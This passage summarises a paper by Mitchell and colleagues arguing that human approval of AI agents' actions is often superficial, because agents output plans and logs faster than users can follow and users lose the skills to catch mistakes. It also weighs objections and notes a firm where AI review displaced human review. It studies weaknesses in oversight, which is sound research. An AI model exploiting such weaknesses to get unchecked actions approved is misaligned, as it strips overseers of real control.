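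Mitchell and colleagues agree with Monperrus that many current approvals are superficial, but they blame how companies design and organise the work. Users have to do their own task while supervising an agent that produces plans, logs and messages faster than anyone can follow. The more the agent handles alone, the less users practise the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to take these human limits as seriously as the agent's abilities.

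The paper answers several objections. One is that people learned to judge search results, so they might also learn to supervise agents. But a search engine doesn't ask anyone to authorise a chain of actions while it is running. Another is that clearer explanations would help. They would, but they can also persuade people to trust a wrong answer. A third is that better training will make oversight unnecessary, but some of that training relies on people's approvals, which become less reliable as the reviewers get worse. The paper also concedes that users may dislike the extra effort its remedies require.

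Their paper makes an argument and lists possible remedies, but it doesn't test whether a reviewer with all of them would outperform a second agent. A company may switch to AI review before anyone has tested this. Newman and colleagues mention a mid-sized firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew just as fast, and AI review largely replaced human review there.
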